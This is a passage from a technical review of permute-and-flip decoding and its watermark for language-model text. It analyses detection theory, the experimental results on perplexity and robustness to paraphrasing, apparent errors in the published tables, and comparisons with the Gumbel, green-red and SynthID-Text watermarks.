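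The claim also concerns one token at a time, averaged over all possible keys. If the same m tokens recur within a text, the generator reuses the same values of r and tends to repeat its earlier choice. The probabilities of whole texts then differ from those of unwatermarked PF. Sander and colleagues describe this problem for the Gumbel scheme, along with a known solution in which the generator stores the contexts it has used and samples without the watermark when one recurs.

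With a fixed key, PF gives the same answer every time a user repeats a prompt, as the Gumbel scheme does. Sander and colleagues call this an important drawback of the Gumbel scheme and note that it can also lead to repetitive loops. Giving the same answer each time weakens one of the main arguments for a random decoder, that users want variety.

TextSeal restores variety with a second key. At each step, the generator uses the second key with probability α (here a mixing rate, 0.1 by default) and the first key otherwise. At the default rate, a text of 400 tokens uses the second key for about 40 of them, at different places on each run. The detector has no record of which key produced which token, so it computes a score under each key and adds the two with weights 1 − α and α.

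This makes the mark harder to detect, because the score from the key the generator did not use is only noise. The signal and the variance of the sum are both multiplied by (1 − α)² + α². At α = 0.1 this factor is 0.82, so the detector needs about 22% more tokens for the same confidence. At α = 0.5 it needs twice as many. Sander and colleagues built and tested the method with Gumbel noise, but this calculation does not depend on the type of noise, so the method should work for PF too.

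Some loss of variety may be hard to avoid. Gloaguen and colleagues consider watermarks that only have to preserve quality on average over the keys. They prove that, for a fixed kind of continuous score, some rule that is deterministic given the scores always achieves the highest average score. In their experiments with several schemes, each set to catch 95% of watermarked texts, those with better quality tended to have less variety.

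### How much room is left for improvement

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, prove a lower bound on missed detections for any statistical watermark. The reason for the bound is simple. A person might write any given text, so at most a share α of keys may flag it, where α is again the false positive rate. If a model writes one particular text 60% of the time and α is 1%, the detector can catch that text in at most 1% of all runs, and at least 59% of runs go undetected. For a watermark that leaves the probabilities P of whole texts unchanged, the miss rate is at least

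Σ max(P(x) − α, 0),

where the sum runs over all possible texts x.

For long texts this bound is usually zero, because no single text has a probability above α. In the two-token example, with PF at Δ = 3 and T = 1, the most likely text of N tokens has probability 0.975^N, which falls below 1% at 183 tokens. From that length on, the bound allows a watermark that detects every text, while the PF watermark would need about 2,500 tokens to detect 99% of texts.

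He et al. show that the bound is achievable, but their constructions need either a detector that knows the model's probabilities for whole texts or shared random numbers tailored to those probabilities. The PF detector has neither, so the gap does not mean that a much better practical scheme is available. Their paper lists PF among existing schemes but does not analyse it.

Two designs from 2025 work one token at a time, as PF does. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (Long, Tsur and colleagues) splits the vocabulary at random, as the green-red scheme does, and optimises how the choice of token depends on the split. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues) also optimises the score that the detector gives each token, with a focus on low-entropy text. Gloaguen and colleagues show that HeavyWater follows from the same optimisation problem as the Gumbel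 watermark if the scores come from a lognormal distribution, which produces very large values more often.

Exponential scores may not be the best choice for PF. The argument for PF's advantage over Gumbel is based on them, and another distribution might carry a stronger signal at the same quality. Gloaguen and colleagues tested six distributions, though not the exponential, in a scheme that, like PF, picks the token with the largest weighted sum of score and log-probability. Distributions that more often produce extreme values did worse. Tsur and colleagues had found the opposite for schemes that keep the model's probabilities exactly unchanged. With binomial scores, Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme detected more texts than the Gumbel watermark at equal perplexity, on 200-token replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

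## What the experiments found

The theorems about PF cover one token at a time, so Zhao and colleagues ran experiments on whole texts. Most of them used Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. It continued 600 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. The first 200 tokens of each passage served as the prompt, and the next 300 served as human-written text for comparison. The chat version of the same model answered 550 questions from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. They also used a smaller model, the chat version of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters.

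For each watermark, Zhao and colleagues generated 500 watermarked and 500 unwatermarked texts of at most 256 tokens, with no top-k or top-p cut-off. All three watermarks used the previous eight tokens as context, and the green-red watermark (KGW) had γ = ½ and δ = 2. They then measured the texts' perplexity with a Llama-2-7B model and dropped the top and bottom 3% of perplexities, because a few extreme texts moved the averages a lot.

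These models are now old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models are much more capable. They also often concentrate more of the probability on a single next word, which affects any watermark that depends on entropy.

### Perplexity and detection at the same temperature

The main results at T = 1 are below. The true positive rates are for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Method | C4: perplexity | C4: true positive rate | Alpaca (chat model): perplexity | Alpaca (chat model): true positive rate |
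|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 12.47 | – | 1.74 | – |
| PF | 8.94 | – | 1.65 | – |
| Green-red watermark | 16.62 | 0.991 | 2.20 | 0.596 |
| Gumbel watermark | 11.41 | 0.988 | 1.70 | 0.858 |
| PF watermark | 8.33 | 0.984 | 1.69 | 0.810 |

On C4, PF's perplexity is 28% lower than softmax's, and the PF watermark's is 27% lower than the Gumbel watermark's. On the chat model, these gaps shrink to 5% without a watermark and less than 1% with one. When measured with the larger Llama-2-13B, the same watermarked answers have slightly lower perplexity with Gumbel (2.35) than with PF (2.37). On TinyLlama, the gap between the watermarks is smaller than on C4 but larger than on the chat model, with a perplexity of 2.36 for PF and 2.67 for Gumbel.

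The chat model leaves little room for improvement. Its perplexity of 1.74 means it is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1.74 tokens. Even greedy decoding only lowers the perplexity to 1.28.

At equal temperature, PF has a lower true positive rate than Gumbel on both models in the table, on TinyLlama (0.986 against 0.995) and on C4 at T = 0.8 (0.980 against 0.982). With 500 texts, the differences on C4 amount to one or two texts and are too small to be meaningful. The difference on the chat model is 24 texts, about twice its standard error, and is in the direction theory predicts. The green-red watermark detects best on C4 and worst on the chat model, and has the highest perplexity on both.

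### How much is the lower perplexity worth?

Lowering the temperature also reduces softmax's perplexity. On C4, it falls from 12.47 at T = 1 to 4.23 at T = 0.8, far below PF's 8.94 at T = 1. Interpolating between the two softmax results on a log scale suggests that softmax would match PF at a temperature of about 0.94, where its stability constant L would be about 2.13 instead of 2. PF's 28% reduction in perplexity is therefore about what softmax would achieve with a 6% lower temperature.

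By the same estimate, the Gumbel watermark would reach the PF watermark's perplexity of 8.33 at about T = 0.94, where its true positive rate should be between 0.982 and 0.988, compared with 0.984 for PF. At this perplexity there is no visible difference in detection between the two, which fits the very small advantage PF has in theory at equal suboptimality.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the PF watermark has the best balance of detection and perplexity. They base this on a plot of true positive rate against perplexity for C4, with T varied from 0.2 to 1.0 and 500 watermarked texts per point. This is a fairer comparison than one at equal temperature. But the perplexity axis is marked only from 1 to 6, so the T = 1 results in the table, all above 8, seem to be missing from the plot. Also, 500 texts per point is a small sample for establishing an advantage that should be slight.

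Zhao and colleagues also ran the green-red watermark with a one-token context and smaller green lists. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.2 reduced the true positive rate from 0.973 to 0.859 and perplexity from 16.31 to 1.79. With a tenth green, the true positive rate fell from 0.690 to 0.628. They report that PF still offered the better trade-off. However, they kept δ at 2 in all of these runs, and a fair comparison would have varied it.

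### False positives and short texts

To check the false positive rate, Zhao and colleagues ran the PF detector with four keys on 3,000 texts without a watermark, half written by people and half by a model. The share of texts flagged stayed close to the rate they had set, for rates from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, only three false positives are expected per key, so the check is weak at that rate. Sander and colleagues ran a much larger test on Wikipedia passages, which is better evidence for low rates. Their test used Gumbel noise, but its results also apply to PF.

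Detection on C4 holds up well in short texts:

| Length in tokens | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.977 |
| 100 | 0.970 |
| 50 | 0.950 |
| 30 | 0.923 |

With an eight-token context, only 22 tokens of a 30-token text are scored, and by the threshold formula their total score must exceed about 34. Over 92% of the texts exceeded it, which shows how much choice the model has when it continues a web page at a high temperature. The chat model is closer to the two-token example with a gap of 3, where a text with the average score per token needed about 575 tokens to reach the threshold. There is no table of short texts for the chat model, but its detection rates would probably be much lower.

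Increasing the length from 100 tokens to 200 hardly improves detection. If the model had the same amount of choice in every text, almost no misses should remain at 200 tokens. The 2% that remain are probably texts in which the model was nearly certain throughout, where extra length adds more noise than signal.

### Paraphrased and edited text

A watermark should also survive some rewriting. Zhao and colleagues tested this on C4 with a paraphrasing model at two settings, the second of which changes the text more, and with random deletion of 30% of the words. For these tests the PF and Gumbel watermarks used a four-token context, and the green-red watermark was run with both four tokens and one. The true positive rates at 1% false positives were:

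| Watermark | Unedited | Paraphrase, first setting | Paraphrase, second setting | 30% of words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PF, four-token context | 0.977 | 0.374 | 0.250 | 0.936 |
| Gumbel, four-token context | 0.979 | 0.367 | 0.239 | 0.941 |
| Green-red, four-token context | 0.996 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.484 |
| Green-red, one-token context | 1.000 | 0.389 | 0.342 | 0.752 |

The PF and Gumbel watermarks are indistinguishable in every column. Paraphrasing prevents most detections of both, so a language model may still have written a text in which the detector finds no watermark.

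Context length explains much of the rest. A token keeps its score only if its whole context survives. When 30% of the words are deleted at random, a surviving token has its one-token context intact about 70% of the time, but its four-token context only about 24% of the time (0.7 to the fourth power). This is why the green-red watermark does much better with a one-token context than with a four-token one.

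PF and Gumbel have the same four-token handicap but still detect nearly 94% of the texts after deletion, because each surviving score can provide more evidence. At γ = ½ and δ = 2, the expected green-red score rises by at most about 0.76 standard deviations per token, however many tokens are plausible, while an even choice among ten tokens raises the expected PF score by 1.93. A quarter of the tokens is therefore enough to detect the watermark in high-entropy text.

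Zhao and colleagues did not test PF or Gumbel with a one-token context, which would presumably make both more robust but increase repetition and weaken secrecy. The main experiments used a longer context of eight tokens, so their watermarks would be more fragile than the ones in this table.

### Lower perplexity is not better writing

Highly predictable text can still be bad. Greedy decoding on C4 has a perplexity of 1.14, by far the lowest in the experiments, but 56% of its five-token sequences are duplicates, compared with 2% for softmax.

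Ceppi and Sanchez (2026), in *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, found a similar effect when they compared versions of the green-red watermark that use different hash functions to assign the colours. At very strong settings, the original hash gave lower perplexity but less diverse text, with a diversity score of 0.40, compared with 0.62 for the new hash and 0.70 for text without a watermark. They attribute the lower perplexity to the model being pushed into repeating similar patterns.

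PF text is mildly repetitive. At T = 0.8 on C4, the share of duplicate five-token sequences is 6% for softmax, 10% for PF, and 13% for PF with the watermark. Some of the improvement in perplexity may come from this repetition, though the texts are not broken.

The other quality measure in the experiments is MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones and gives a score close to 1 when they are statistically similar. It doesn't consistently favor PF:

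| | Softmax | PF | Gumbel watermark | PF watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, T = 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| C4, T = 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Alpaca, chat model | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Alpaca, TinyLlama | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Without a watermark, PF does worse than softmax in three of the four rows. With a watermark, it beats Gumbel twice, ties once and loses once. But these scores look too noisy to support a ranking, because adding the watermark to PF on C4 at T = 1 raises MAUVE from 0.90 to 0.99, even though the watermark is supposed to leave each token's probabilities unchanged.

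The experiments included no human ratings and no tasks with right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether readers would prefer PF's text or whether a model using PF would answer more questions correctly.

Zhao and colleagues also did not test stability in their experiments, since they never perturbed the logits and recorded how much each decoder's output changed. The claim that permute-and-flip decoding is "optimally stable" is therefore supported only by the proofs.

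### Two oddities in the results

Perplexity is lower with the watermark than without it in seven of eight comparisons, which cover softmax and PF decoding with two models on Alpaca and at two temperatures on C4. The exception is PF on the chat model. On C4 at T = 1, perplexity falls from 12.47 to 11.41 when the Gumbel watermark is added to softmax, and from 8.94 to 8.33 when the PF watermark is added to PF. Each drop is a little over two standard errors. Both watermarks are distortion-free at each step, so they should not change perplexity.

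Repeated contexts may cause the drop in perplexity, because they can start loops, and loops are very predictable. The share of duplicate five-token sequences does rise in all eight comparisons, usually by one to three percentage points. Zhao and colleagues take the closeness of the two PF perplexities as a sign that the watermark does little harm to quality. They may be right, but if repetition caused the drop, the lower perplexity would reflect a small loss of quality even though it normally counts as an improvement.

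The second oddity is in the greedy results. Greedy decoding ignores temperature, because dividing all logits by the same number doesn't change which is largest. The C4 results should therefore be identical at T = 1 and T = 0.8, but perplexity is 1.14 at T = 1 and 1.28 at T = 0.8, and MAUVE rises from 0.05 to 0.93. Every number in the T = 0.8 row matches the greedy row for the chat model on Alpaca, so someone probably copied it into the wrong place. The error doesn't affect the comparison of PF with softmax, but it makes greedy decoding look good at generating web text.

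### Tests by other groups

No independent test of PF appears to have been published as of December 2026. The code is available in MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit that puts many watermarking schemes behind one interface and that added PF on 12 March 2025, according to its project page. An outside contributor, Zian Wang, supplied the implementation, though Xuandong Zhao is one of the toolkit's co-authors. *MarkLLM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported the toolkit's own evaluation, which covered nine algorithms and was done before PF was added.

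Later studies that use the toolkit leave out PF. *Signature filtering* (2026) tests four schemes, including green-red and Gumbel, on six models. *MarkSec*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), attacks six schemes, including green-red and SynthID-Text. The usual baselines for distortion-free watermarks are Gumbel, SynthID-Text and an inverse-transform scheme. Tsur and colleagues use all three in their experiments, as does *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025). Ceppi and Sanchez cite PF but do not test it.

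In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues (2026) compare eight methods on seven tasks with low, medium and high entropy. Their abstract doesn't name the methods, so PF could be among them. They find that current methods struggle to perform consistently across entropy levels. The gap between C4 and the chat model in the PF experiments is an example of this inconsistency. They also find that ordinary things users do to a text, without meaning to remove the watermark, can weaken it substantially.

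The most relevant outside comparison comes from Meta's *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model rewrote existing passages while adding a watermark. In the main test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rephrased 100 Dickens passages of about 200 tokens each. The researchers varied each scheme's settings and plotted detection strength against text quality, which they measured mainly by how predictable the text was to another model.

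Under top-p sampling, the Gumbel watermark had the best trade-off, ahead of SynthID-Text, the green-red watermark, and the green-red relatives DiPMark and MorphMark. The other schemes improved a lot when Fernandez and colleagues replaced random sampling with beam search, so the ranking depends on the decoder.

The Meta study did not test PF. Because PF performs so much like Gumbel in theory and in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, it would probably have ranked near the top too, but this is a guess, and no results have been published for PF combined with top-p. The Meta study weakens the case for treating green-red as the main baseline. A new watermark has to improve on Gumbel, and PF's measured advantage over Gumbel is small.

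Fernandez and colleagues also found that larger models are harder to watermark, because they concentrate more probability on the likeliest next tokens. When Llama models rewrote computer code at T = 1.4, the Gumbel detector caught 29% of the working programs from the 8-billion-parameter model and practically none from the 70-billion-parameter model, at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Code is an extreme case, but the same tendency appeared in the Dickens passages. The chat results of Zhao and colleagues are therefore likely to be a better guide than the C4 results to how PF would perform in a current assistant, and even they may be optimistic.

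### What companies use

No company is known to have deployed PF decoding or its watermark. For comparison, Google uses the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini. SynthID-Text draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs them through a knockout tournament in which a keyed random function decides each match. It has a mode that preserves the underlying decoder's probabilities, as the Gumbel and PF watermarks do, and that decoder can be ordinary softmax sampling.

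Speed is unlikely to prevent providers from adopting PF. Zhao and colleagues report no timings, and PF needs a keyed random number for every token in the vocabulary at every step, while SynthID-Text can work on a shortlist of tokens. But the green-red variant that Ceppi and Sanchez built also computes a number for each of about 152,000 tokens, and it added less than 1% to generation time on a single graphics card. A provider would have more reason to worry about replacing its decoder with PF, since the only public evidence on that change is one set of experiments on models from 2023 and early 2024.
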